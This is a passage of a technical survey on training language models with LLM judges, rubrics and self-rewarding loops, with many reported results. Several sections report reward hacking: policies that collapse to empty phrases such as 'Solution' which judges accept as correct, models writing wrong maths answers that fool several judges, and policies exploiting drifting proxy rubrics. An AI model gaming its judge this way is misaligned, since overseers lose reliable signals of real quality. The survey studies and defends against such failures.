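Some reported gains are hard to interpret because they measure the reward itself. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes repeatedly splitting broad criteria into finer ones, and reports that this raised the reward by up to 160% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier rubric methods. Different rubrics define different rewards, so these percentages do not fairly compare the policies. The paper's improvements on two outside benchmarks are better evidence. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the score on held-out rubrics rose from 26.1% to 71.7% with GRPO, compared with 41.8% with supervised fine-tuning. The held-out questions were new, but the grading procedure was the same as in training.

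Judging takes a large share of the compute. With 16 answers per prompt and 7 to 20 criteria, the judge makes 112 to 320 checks per prompt, or 16 if it gives each answer one overall score. A smaller judge can reduce the compute needed. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model that wrote out its verdicts with a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal state of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. The probe learned from 500 answers that GPT-4o had labelled, at a cost of about $2.43. Judging took 2.33 hours with the probe and 24.98 hours with the larger model. The policy trained with the probe also scored higher, at 0.643 against 0.594, when GPT-4o graded both.

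### Kimi K2 as its own judge

The Chinese company Moonshot AI combined rubrics with self-judging in Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), a program or a separate judge checked answers to tasks such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model judged its own answers, as Self-Rewarding language models do.

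The team first included preference data in supervised fine-tuning so that the model could act as a judge. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote several answers to a prompt and then ranked them by comparing them in pairs against a set of rubrics. These rubrics came in three groups:

- Core rubrics, which applied generally, covered clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery.
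- Prescriptive rubrics banned two habits that could win over a judge without improving the answer: opening with praise for the user or the question, and explaining why the answer is good.
- Human-written rubrics covered particular kinds of instruction.

The pairwise comparisons supply rewards, and no DPO is involved. Write r̄ for the average reward of the answers to a prompt, and p_old for the policy that sampled them. For each answer, training minimises

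```
( r(y) − r̄ − τ · log[ p(y) / p_old(y) ] )²
```

This is zero when p(y) = p_old(y) · exp((r(y) − r̄)/τ), which is close to the tilted policy from the DPO derivation, with τ in place of β. The reference is the previous iteration's policy, so K2 resets its reference model, as DNO does.

K2 differs from Self-Rewarding in how its judge improves. Moonshot AI kept training K2's judging on the model's latest answers to tasks with checkable results, which provided an outside standard of correctness. Moonshot AI hoped that learning to recognise sound solutions would also make K2 better at judging essays. That is plausible for errors of reasoning but less so for matters of taste, on which mathematics problems offer little guidance.

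K2 scored well for its time on open-ended tests, with win rates of 54.5% on hard prompts and 85.0% on creative writing in the second version of Arena-Hard. These results come from the whole training process, so they do not show how much the self-judging added.

The team acknowledges that K2 may sometimes sound more certain than it should, because the rubrics discourage hedging and self-qualification and reward a single clear recommendation. A criterion that removes empty disclaimers can also remove honest doubt, and optimising against it will push the model in that direction on every prompt.

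Rubrics are also used to train agents, which act over many turns. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a compact model whose training used rubrics to score each turn on points such as whether a tool call was accurate and how much useful information it produced. These scores penalise recurring mistakes where they happen, whereas a single reward at the end would not show which turn went wrong. The developers trained the model only on fairly easy, short tasks, because these gave more stable training and larger gains for a model of this size.

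### Updating the rubric as the policy changes

A policy can learn to exploit a fixed rubric, just as it can a frozen reward model. One remedy is to rewrite the rubric during training. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tests how well this works when expert judgment is scarce.

A strong model took the place of a human expert in two settings. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. The expert scored only some of the answers and wrote detailed feedback on them. A copy of the policy's starting model, called the proxy, supplied the rewards for training.

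Each rubric update used the following procedure:

1. Sample new answers from the current policy and have the expert grade some of them.
2. Have a strong model write candidate rubrics from ten of these gradings. There were 20 candidates for the stories and 10 for the plans.
3. Check how closely the proxy agrees with the expert under each rubric on 800 to 960 validation answers, and keep the best three.
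4. Train the policy with GRPO for 50 steps, averaging the proxy's scores over the three rubrics.
5. Ask the expert to grade about 100 answers. If the expert's score has dropped clearly, return to step 1. Otherwise continue training.

Ye and Benton report results as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert gradings and raised the score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans:

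| Source of the training reward | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy with the original grading prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy with updated rubrics | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Proxy fine-tuned on the expert's written gradings | 80% to 100% | 100% |

Rubric updates needed 30 to 50 times fewer expert gradings than direct training, but for Haiku 4.5 they did no better than the original prompt. In both settings, almost all the gain in the expert's score came by the first update. In the story runs, the proxy soon gave nearly every answer close to full marks.

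The proxy kept drifting because the policy changed faster than a new rubric could correct it. Ye and Benton measured drift by the correlation between the proxy's and the expert's judgments of which answers to a prompt were above average. The correlation fell during training, and a new rubric generally did not restore it to its starting level. The expert's score sometimes fell even while the correlation was positive. They checked every 50 steps because they found the damage hard to undo once the policy had learned to exploit the proxy.

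Fine-tuning the proxy on new gradings worked much better. The most data-efficient version for Qwen3-8B started with 3,000 gradings, added 1,500 every 500 steps, and recovered about 80% of the possible improvement. The expert's written feedback was essential. A proxy that learned only the numerical scores started to fail within 200 steps of every update, even with as much data as the largest fine-tuning run.

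The study covers two tasks with one or two runs of each method, and a model's preferences may be more consistent than a human expert's. Still, its results are evidence against relying on prompt updates alone over a long run. Shan and Shao raise a related concern that when a system updates the rubric and the policy together, errors can feed back between the two and the criteria can drift.

### Judges fooled by empty answers

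A policy can also exploit the judge far more crudely. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference solution and output yes or no. The policy stopped solving the problems and began writing only phrases such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge marked as correct. Answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply.

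The team then tested ten such empty answers, including a blank space and a colon, on questions from five datasets. The table gives the share that each judge accepted as correct, on average and for the worst combination of phrase and dataset:

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
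| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with empty answers in its training data | 0.1% | 2.9% |

All of these models have successors, so the rates for current judges may differ. The more lasting lesson is that ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the problem. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders on normal answers, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88, yet it accepted two-thirds of the empty ones. Normal test sets contain few empty answers, but a policy in training will learn to produce them if the judge rewards them.

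Larger judges were not safer, and among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters offered the best balance between accuracy and resistance. Asking the judge to reason and then taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B to 40.4%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the answer and the reference, cut the rate for Qwen2.5-72B on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. This works for mathematics, but in other subjects a judge often needs the question.

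Zhao and colleagues proposed fixing this by training the judge on examples of the trick. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them all as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. None of the added sentences matched the phrases in the test. The resulting judge rejected nearly every empty answer and agreed with people as well as before. The table shows that ordinary fine-tuning had already removed most of the weakness, and that the extra examples mainly improved the worst cases. They have not tested phrases at the end of an answer, such as a claim to have checked the result.

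These judges graded against a reference answer, not a rubric, so the rates do not carry over directly. A list of specific criteria should make it harder for an empty answer to pass, except on pitfall criteria, which an empty answer meets automatically. Testing the judge on a few hundred blank and one-line answers before a run takes very little compute and shows what scores they earn. Moonshot AI added a similar safeguard for instruction-following tasks, a separate check for answers that contained false claims of having followed an instruction.

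### When to use rubrics instead of pairs

Rubrics suit tasks where someone can list what a good answer must contain, but the list changes from prompt to prompt, as in medical advice, scientific explanations and research reports. They are especially useful when good reference answers exist or the judge is small. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped judges of every size pick the better of two HealthBench answers, and helped the smallest most. Rubrics also make errors easier to trace, because a developer can see which criterion an answer failed.

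If a program can check the whole answer, there is little reason to use a judge to check correctness, though a rubric can still assess the reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones did better than using either alone.

Comparing pairs of answers works better when people can recognise quality but struggle to describe it, as with humour, tone or fiction. In Ye and Benton's work on stories, separate rubrics for each prompt produced almost no gain, though they had worked very well in medicine. Showing the proxy a few of the expert's graded examples for each prompt recovered about 35% of the possible improvement. For creative writing, Kimi K2 combined the two approaches by giving the judge a rubric of what to look for and having it compare two answers.

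Training on preference pairs also takes fewer judge calls. One pass of reinforcement learning over 20,000 prompts with 16 answers each requires the judge to grade 320,000 answers while training waits, whereas DNO needed about 64,000 scoring calls for three rounds and could make them between training runs. Shan and Shao describe methods that combine the two approaches by turning rubric scores into preference pairs and training on them with DPO.

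## When the judge stops improving

Yuan and colleagues expected a policy that grades itself to become a better judge, but their model's judging score rose only three points over two rounds. Later teams ran more rounds, mostly with smaller models, and tested the judge along the way. In most of their runs the judge stopped improving within a round or two, and in some it got worse.

When a judge stops improving, its agreement with a fixed set of human rankings stops rising. It also tends to give most answers the same high score, so many prompts end in ties, and the chosen and rejected answers become so similar that the policy learns little from them. The policy's benchmark scores can keep rising for several rounds after the judge has stalled, so they are a poor way to detect the problem.

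### Training the judge as well as the answers

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu and colleagues tried to prevent the stall by adding pairs made of gradings to the usual pairs of answers. One model has three roles: the actor writes answers, the judge grades them on Self-Rewarding's five-point scale, and the meta-judge compares two gradings of the same answer. A round works like this:

1. The model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and grades each answer eleven times. The average scores determine the chosen and rejected answers, with a rule that favours shorter answers when scores are close.
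2. For each prompt, the team takes the answer whose eleven scores vary most, since the judge is least certain about it.
3. The meta-judge reads the answer, the scoring rubric and two of the gradings, and picks the more accurate grading. It does this for every pair of gradings, in both orders.
4. An Elo calculation, like the one that ranks chess players, turns the results into a rating for each grading. The highest-rated grading becomes the chosen one and the lowest-rated the rejected one.
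5. DPO trains the model on both kinds of pair together.

To offset position bias, the method gives less weight to wins from the position that wins more often. If the first-listed grading won 70% of all comparisons, a win from the first position would count as 0.3 and a win from the second as 0.7. The method needs up to 187 judging calls per prompt, compared with 12 in Self-Rewarding.

The starting model was Llama 3 8B Instruct, fine-tuned on the seed gradings from Self-Rewarding. The baseline was ordinary Self-Rewarding with a similar length rule. Agreement with people was measured on 580 human-ranked answers to 190 Open Assistant prompts.

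| Stage | AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled), Self-Rewarding | AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled), Meta-Rewarding | Agreement with people, Self-Rewarding | Agreement with people, Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After seed gradings | 25.5% | 25.5% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
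| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 61.5% | 63.0% |

The policies improved in every round, but the judges did not. Meta-Rewarding's judge peaked in the second round and ended where it had started, while the Self-Rewarding judge ended slightly below its starting point. The test has roughly 600 pairs, so each agreement figure has a standard error of about two points, and the peak may be partly noise. Still, neither judge improved steadily, as Yuan and colleagues reported for a 70-billion-parameter model.

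Wu and colleagues suggest that the fall occurred because the model's own answers drifted away from the human-written ones in the test, and the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this explanation. If that were the only cause, the judge should have kept improving on model-written answers. However, on 170 pairs of answers from the original Llama model, its agreement with GPT-4 stayed between 55% and 59% in all four rounds, compared with 56% for the untrained Llama model.

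In another test, the judge picked the best and worst of seven answers, and GPT-4 checked the choice. With ties excluded, the Meta-Rewarding judge led the baseline by 12 points after the second round but by less than one point after the fourth (79.3% against 78.4%).

So a better judge probably does not explain Meta-Rewarding's four-point lead on AlpacaEval in the last round. The lead on Arena-Hard was smaller, 29.1% against 27.3%, and the confidence intervals overlap. Each method was run only once, and Tsai and colleagues saw repeated runs of one recipe differ by more than this.

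### High scores and ties

The meta-judge developed biases. In the first round it preferred the grading with the higher score 63.0% of the time, and after one round of training this rose to 97.7%. When the two gradings gave the same score, it chose the first-listed one 87.8% of the time, up from 47.8%.

Training on pairs chosen this way mostly makes the judge give higher scores. Its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. Wu and colleagues then stopped training the judge and used only answer pairs in the last two rounds. The judge had also begun to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although it was prompted to use whole points. This helped a little, because finer scores can separate answers that would otherwise tie.

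*RecurSE* (2026) describes a similar failure in a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. A copy of the judge audits the judge's reasoning, and the audit sets the reward. When the judge and its auditor shared a prompt template and answer format, training that made "yes" more likely in the verdicts also made it more likely in the audits, so the rewards rose without any gain in accuracy.

Ties are also a problem before training. In *IPO*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested the five-point grading prompt on RewardBench and found that small models often gave both answers the same score. They instead ask the model whether an answer is good and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. They call this method implicit preference optimization, and it is unrelated to the IPO loss used in online AI feedback.

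| Judge | Five-point grade | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 31.9% | 69.1% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.4% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 49.8% | 77.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the low figures in the middle column mostly reflect ties, which count as errors. These models could often tell the better answer from the worse one but gave both the same score on the five-point scale. The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because Garg and colleagues selected a separate prompt for each of four kinds of task. With prompts selected for the wrong kind, Qwen's accuracy dropped to 58.4%. A loop with mixed tasks would have to sort them by kind first.

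### Chosen and rejected answers grow alike

In Self-Rewarding, the chosen and rejected answers both come from the latest policy, so they improve together. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* tracked the score gap between them over four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, using GPT-4o mini as the scorer. The average gap shrank to about a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of the two answers became more similar.

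The DPO update shows why this matters. For a chosen answer a and a rejected answer b, it is proportional to

```
β · (1 − σ(z)) · ( ∇ log p(a) − ∇ log p(b) )
```

Here ∇ log p(a) is the change to the model's parameters that would make answer a more likely, and z is the policy's implied reward gap. If the two answers are nearly the same, the two changes almost cancel. The weight 1 − σ(z) cannot make up for this because it never exceeds 1. The paper proves that the difference in brackets is at most a constant times the distance between the two answers' internal representations.

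The judge may also have become worse at telling answers apart, which would help explain the ninefold shrinkage of the gap. A judge that chose at random would produce a gap near zero on an outside scorer's scale, however varied the answers were. The rising similarity still suggests that the answers did converge.

The remedy draws the two answers from different stages of training:

1. The current policy and the initial SFT model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current policy scores them all.
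2. The current policy's best answer becomes the chosen one. The rejected one is the lowest-scoring answer from either model.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
4. The future model writes seven more answers. If the current policy scores one of them above the chosen answer, it takes that answer's place.
5. DPO starts again from the current policy, using the improved pairs.

Each round trains twice, so the team compared two rounds of this method with four of Self-Rewarding. The table gives each method's best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the grader:

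| Policy | SFT | Self-Rewarding | Temporal Self-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 19.9% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0% | 35.6% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 21.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.7% | 25.5% | 30.6% |

The gains are large for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and modest for the 70-billion-parameter one. The smallest model gained nothing on this measure, and Self-Rewarding had barely improved it either. According to the paper, the method amplifies whatever improvement Self-Rewarding produces, so it cannot help when Self-Rewarding produces none.

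Most of the benefit came from the old rejected answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, a version without the future model reached 25.7% in four rounds, 5.8 points above Self-Rewarding, while the full method was 8.0 points above it.

This is surprising, because the policy soon stops writing answers like the SFT model's worst ones, and Tang and colleagues found that penalising answers a policy would not write helps little. The policy might also learn to recognise the old model's writing, as in He and colleagues' experiments. Temporal Self-Rewarding uses the old model's answer only if it scores lowest, which will happen more often as the policy improves. Two to four rounds may be too few for either problem to appear.

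A wider gap does not make the judge more accurate. With either method, the 6-billion-parameter version of Auto-J, an outside judge, did about as well as self-judging, and the 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better.

### Checking the judge against itself

A model trained with DPO can judge responses by the grade it gives when prompted or by the reward implied by the DPO derivation. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared the two in a Self-Rewarding loop with Mistral 7B. The two judgments differed on 48% to 52% of pairs in all three rounds, even on the pairs the model had just trained on.

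If either judge guesses at random, the two will disagree about 50% of the time, however good the other is. The prompted judge did seem to be guessing, since its accuracy on part of RewardBench was only about 50%. With Mistral 7B Instruct as the starting model, its accuracy was about 60%.

The fix, self-consistent internal rewards (SCIR), starts with unlabelled pairs of answers. At every training step, both judges estimate the probability that one answer is better. When either judge is more than 70% confident, an extra loss term pulls the other's estimate towards its own and discourages estimates near 50%. DPO then trains only on the pairs where both judges prefer the same answer.

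| Training | Mistral 7B, before | Mistral 7B, after three rounds | Mistral 7B Instruct, before | Mistral 7B Instruct, after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding, prompted grades | 10.7% | 10.7% | 23.5% | 24.0% |
| Self-Rewarding, implied reward | 10.7% | 14.2% | – | – |
| Outside reward model | 10.2% | 15.9% | – | – |
| SCIR | 10.8% | 24.9% | 22.1% | 35.0% |

On AlpacaEval 2.0's length-controlled win rate, ordinary Self-Rewarding improved slightly in the first round and then lost the gain, while SCIR kept improving. The raw win rate of Self-Rewarding with Mistral 7B Instruct rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, so the stall was visible only after correcting for length.

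Agreement between two judges is a useful filter. If one judge is right 60% of the time, the other 65%, and their errors are independent, they agree on 53% of pairs and are right on 74% of those. But training the judges to agree makes their errors more alike, so their agreement should become less informative over time. Zhou and colleagues did not see this in three rounds. With Mistral 7B Instruct, the accuracy of the agreed labels rose with each round of SCIR and fell under ordinary Self-Rewarding.

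*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the judge with its own previous version. The current model and the previous round's model each rank five answers to every prompt. The consistency rate C is the share of answer pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. C is then used as the label in the soft-label loss from RLAIF.

The results cover five question-answering and maths tests, scored by exact match, so no LLM grader affects them. The table gives the average score for a Llama 3 model:

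| Stage | Self-Rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Round 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| Round 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| Round 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| Round 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| Round 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

This is the clearest published case of a self-rewarding loop getting worse over time, but its method differs slightly from the original. The baseline ranks answers by the implied reward because grading prompts worked even less well with models of this size. An implied reward favours answers that earlier training has already made more likely, so errors can compound easily. CREAM slowed the decline, but its performance still peaked in the third round.

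CREAM also reports two different averages of C for its first round, 0.39 in one table and 0.73 in another. At 0.39, the loss would train the policy to slightly prefer the answer it had ranked lower. Wang and colleagues call 0.39 acceptable, and the scores did rise in that round, but a floor of 0.5 on C would be safer.

An outside judge worked much better for a weaker starting model. With Llama 2, two rounds of Self-Rewarding lowered the average from 49.4% to 40.1%, while CREAM reached 50.5%. A specialised reward model that also used the tests' own answer labels reached 59.4%.

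### Judging one step at a time

Self-Rewarding did little to improve performance in mathematics, perhaps partly because a single score is a poor way to judge a long solution. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o's scores for whole solutions agreed with human judgments 32% of the time, while its comparisons between two candidate next steps agreed 88% of the time.

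They therefore applied the loop to individual steps. The policy writes six candidates for the next step, and the same model compares them in pairs. The candidate with the most wins becomes the chosen step, and the one with the fewest becomes the rejected step. The solution continues from the chosen step. If all six tie, the search goes back one step. DPO then trains on the step pairs, given the problem and the steps so far.

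The policies were the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math. Before the loop, the team trained both on about 4,200 examples to judge steps. A separate reward model and OpenAI's o1 had to agree on the better step in each example, so the judge started with strong outside supervision.

| Model | After seed training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, average of six maths tests | 51.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
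| 7B, judge accuracy | 92.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| 72B, average of six maths tests | 55.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |
| 72B, judge accuracy | 95.6% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.6% |

The judge's accuracy was essentially flat. Its largest change amounts to only six of the test's 500 examples, though Zhang and colleagues read the figures as a slight dip followed by a recovery as the models got better at mathematics. The policies still improved, so a judge that starts out accurate can apparently support several rounds of training without getting any better.

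The averages overstate the gains. Two of the six tests are the 2024 AIME and 2023 AMC competitions, which have only 30 and 40 problems. The larger model answered three more problems correctly on one and five more on the other, and these eight answers account for about four-fifths of its improvement. On the larger MATH test, the 72-billion-parameter model gained one point and the 7-billion-parameter model gained 3.8. Self-Rewarding with whole-solution scores gained 1.2 points on MATH with the smaller model and lost 0.3 with the larger.

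### What the convergence theorem covers

The proof by Fu and colleagues seems to promise that a self-rewarding loop will recover from a bad start. Because the reward is the policy's own log-probability, each round makes likely answers likelier. If one round reaches its exact optimum, the tilted policy from the DPO derivation becomes

```
new p(y) = p(y)^(1 + 1/β) / Z
```

Suppose β is 1 and a prompt has two possible answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The first answer's probability rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, whether or not that answer is right.

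The theorem measures the quality of the starting model by κ, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the policy's top answer. A top answer with a probability of one half gives 2, and one with a probability of one in a thousand gives 1,000. After a single round on n pairs, there are hard cases in which the chance of failure (a top answer with a probability of one half or less) is at least on the order of √(κ/n). For T rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, the chance of failure is at most

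```
2/(γ·√n) · [ 1/√c  +  √κ / (1 + √(n·c))^((T−1)/2) ]
```

Here c is the lowest probability that any round's policy gives to its top answer on any prompt, and γ is the smallest log-probability gap between the top answer and the runner-up. Only the second term in the brackets depends on κ, and only that term shrinks as the rounds go on.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because further rounds can at most halve the bound. The minimum c is taken over a set that includes the starting model, so κ can never exceed 1/c, and the term that vanishes is never larger than the term that stays.

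The bound also becomes useless for long answers. For a one-word answer with c = 0.25, γ = 0.5 and n = 10,000, the first term gives a bound of about 8%. If an answer has 300 tokens and the most likely choice for each token has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion, and the bound is far above 100%.

The theorem therefore applies to loops that use the model's own certainty as the reward on tasks with short answers. Fu and colleagues cite reasoning experiments in which such rewards beat trained reward models. The theorem does not cover loops that use a grading prompt, because a likely answer can get a low grade. It also does not predict accuracy. CREAM's baseline used a related reward, and its scores fell for four rounds in a row.

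### Noticing a stall in time

Most of these teams tested the judge on too few examples to detect a small change. At an agreement rate of about 65%, detecting a three-point change between two rounds takes about 2,000 pairs if the two measurements are independent. Reusing the same pairs each round reduces that number somewhat. Some of the pairs should come from the current policy.

Several warning signs need no human labels. The judge's average score may creep towards the top of the scale, or fewer prompts may yield a usable pair, as happened in Self-Rewarding. A stronger outside model can score a few hundred chosen and rejected answers each round to show whether the gap between their scores is closing.

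Validation accuracy can also be misleading. In *RecurSE*, accuracy on a set of hard examples kept rising late in training while the auditor that set the rewards became less reliable. The paper proposes a separate validation measure for deciding when to stop training. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats the verifier as the common bottleneck of self-training methods and highlights a proposal to train it.

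Adding more judges may not help much. Zhou's self-judging Qwen 3 models learned to give wrong maths answers that also fooled judges from the Llama and Gemma families. Even when three judges from different families all had to approve an answer, the panel accepted 55% of the wrong ones.

A check against correct answers that the judge never saw exposed the problem. A judge cannot approve more than 100% of answers, so its pass rate can exceed the policy's true accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. With 20% of answers correct, the gap can reach 80 points, and in Zhou's run it reached 74. With 90% correct, it cannot exceed 10. An outside check is therefore most useful on the prompts the policy most often gets wrong.

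## Length growth and other biases, in training and in testing

A judge can be right most of the time and still lead the policy astray if its mistakes all lean the same way. The most visible sign is length. The table gives the average length of the policy's answers, in characters, in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues (first row) and in the re-implementation of DNO by Tsai and colleagues (the others):

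| Policy and training judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, itself | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o | 2,237 | 3,281 | 3,626 | 3,786 |
| Mistral 7B, GPT-4o | 1,375 | 2,424 | 5,365 | 7,506 |
| Mistral 7B, Mistral Large 2 | 1,375 | 8,264 | 5,365 | 7,699 |

Longer answers can be better, and an average can exaggerate how much length grew. The final Llama 3.1 policy had a median answer of 2,796 characters, about 1,000 below its average, because roughly 5% of its answers reached or came close to the 4,096-token limit. Tsai and colleagues did not count the cut-off answers in the Mistral runs.

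On the prompts used to train Mistral, GPT-4o's own answers averaged 1,150 to 1,450 characters, while Mistral's grew from 806 to 2,951 over the same rounds, so the policies were not copying GPT-4o's length. The scoring rubric also included conciseness. The growth must have come from the way the loop selects and trains on answers.

### How a slight preference grows

Dong and colleagues sampled several answers to each of 2,000 prompts from their SFT model and measured the correlation between answer length and reward. The average correlation was 0.06 for their own reward model and 0.19 for UltraRM-13B. Both correlations are weak, and a developer checking individual scores would probably not notice either.

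Choosing the best and worst of several answers magnifies a judge's length bias. With eight answers per prompt, the best and worst scores are about 2.8 standard deviations apart on average. If length and reward are both roughly normal, the chosen answer will be longer than the rejected one by an average of 2.8 standard deviations of length times the correlation between length and reward. If the standard deviation of length is 500 characters, the gap is about 85 characters with the first judge and 270 with the second.

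DPO then trains on thousands of such pairs. The differences in content vary from pair to pair, but the preferred answer is usually the longer one, so length is an easy pattern to learn. The policy's implied reward is also a sum over tokens, so a longer answer has more terms that can add up to a large gap between the two answers' rewards.

Repeated rounds compound a judge's length bias if the reference model is reset each time. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1. At β = 0.1, the tilted policy from the DPO derivation makes the longer answer e^(0.1/0.1), or 2.7, times as likely as the shorter one. If the SFT model wrote them equally often, the policy now writes the longer one 73% of the time. Resetting the reference model multiplies the odds by 2.7 again every round, so after three rounds the policy writes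 the longer answer 95% of the time. With a fixed reference, it stays at 73%. Real loops can be more biased than this, because a reward model that always ranks the longer answer first turns a 52.5% preference into a 100% preference.

### Subtracting a penalty

The simplest repair is to charge for length when ranking the answers. Dong and colleagues replaced the reward r with

```
r(a) − λ·|a|        λ = 0.001,  |a| = length of the answer in characters
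```

An answer that is 1,000 characters longer must therefore earn one extra point of reward to break even, which in the Bradley-Terry model means that 73% of judgments would favour it. Here is an example with invented scores:

| Answer | Length | Reward | Penalty | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,800 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| B | 900 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Without the penalty, A is the chosen answer. Its lead of 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% preference, is smaller than the penalty for its 900 extra characters, so applying the penalty makes B the chosen answer and A the rejected one.

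Dong and colleagues ran their loop with and without the penalty. The table also includes the run with UltraRM-13B, which had no penalty. Lengths are averages over the Arena-Hard prompts, in the units the paper reports.

| Run | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Length | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.3% | 29.1% | 656 | 80.7% | 64.6% |
| λ = 0.001 | 38.1% | 22.1% | 382 | 78.8% | 66.5% |
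| UltraRM-13B | 20.7% | 24.3% | 745 | 78.9% | 63.7% |

The length penalty raised the score by 6.8 points on one chat test and lowered it by 7.0 on Arena-Hard. Dong and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard rewards wordiness because it does not correct for length. The last row supports this, since the wordiest policy beat the concise one on Arena-Hard despite a weaker judge. But Arena-Hard's prompts were chosen to be demanding, and some may need long answers. People would have to read both sets of answers to determine how much of the 7.0-point difference came from padding.

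### Balancing the pairs

The right value of λ depends on the judge, because each reward model has its own scale. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to set it from the data. Its method, DICE, starts with a policy already trained with one round of DPO and uses that policy's implicit reward as the judge. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the best and worst form a pair.

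Without a length penalty, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues tried many penalties and kept the one that brought the average difference closest to zero. With that penalty, 0.023 per character, the chosen answers were on average 21 characters shorter. The search only re-ranks answers that already have scores, so it needs no extra training runs or benchmark. The penalty is 23 times the one in RLHF Workflow, so copying a penalty from another recipe is a bad idea.

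They tested the choice by training Zephyr 7B, a chat model based on Mistral 7B, for one round on the new pairs alone:

| Penalty per character | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 15.4% | 2,570 |
| 0.023 (balanced) | 18.9% | 19.3% | 2,109 |
| 0.046 (doubled) | 14.4% | 9.1% | 876 |

The starting model scored 12.7% and 10.7%. Without a penalty, nearly all of the improvement in the raw win rate disappeared after the length correction. Doubling the penalty made the answers so short that the raw win rate fell below the starting model's. The balanced penalty improved both win rates, but the answers were still fairly long, so balancing the pairs slows length growth but does not set a target length.

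The full method also fills half of each round's training set with pairs from UltraFeedback, which were labeled without humans and used in the first round of DPO. After two rounds it scored 20.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with Zephyr, and 27.6% with a Llama 3 8B model that had started at 18.2%. Chen and colleagues chose β using scores on the same benchmark, so these results are somewhat optimistic. They report no further improvement after three rounds.

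Making chosen and rejected answers equally long on average removes the simplest shortcut, but the chosen answers could still have more headings, more lists or a more confident tone.

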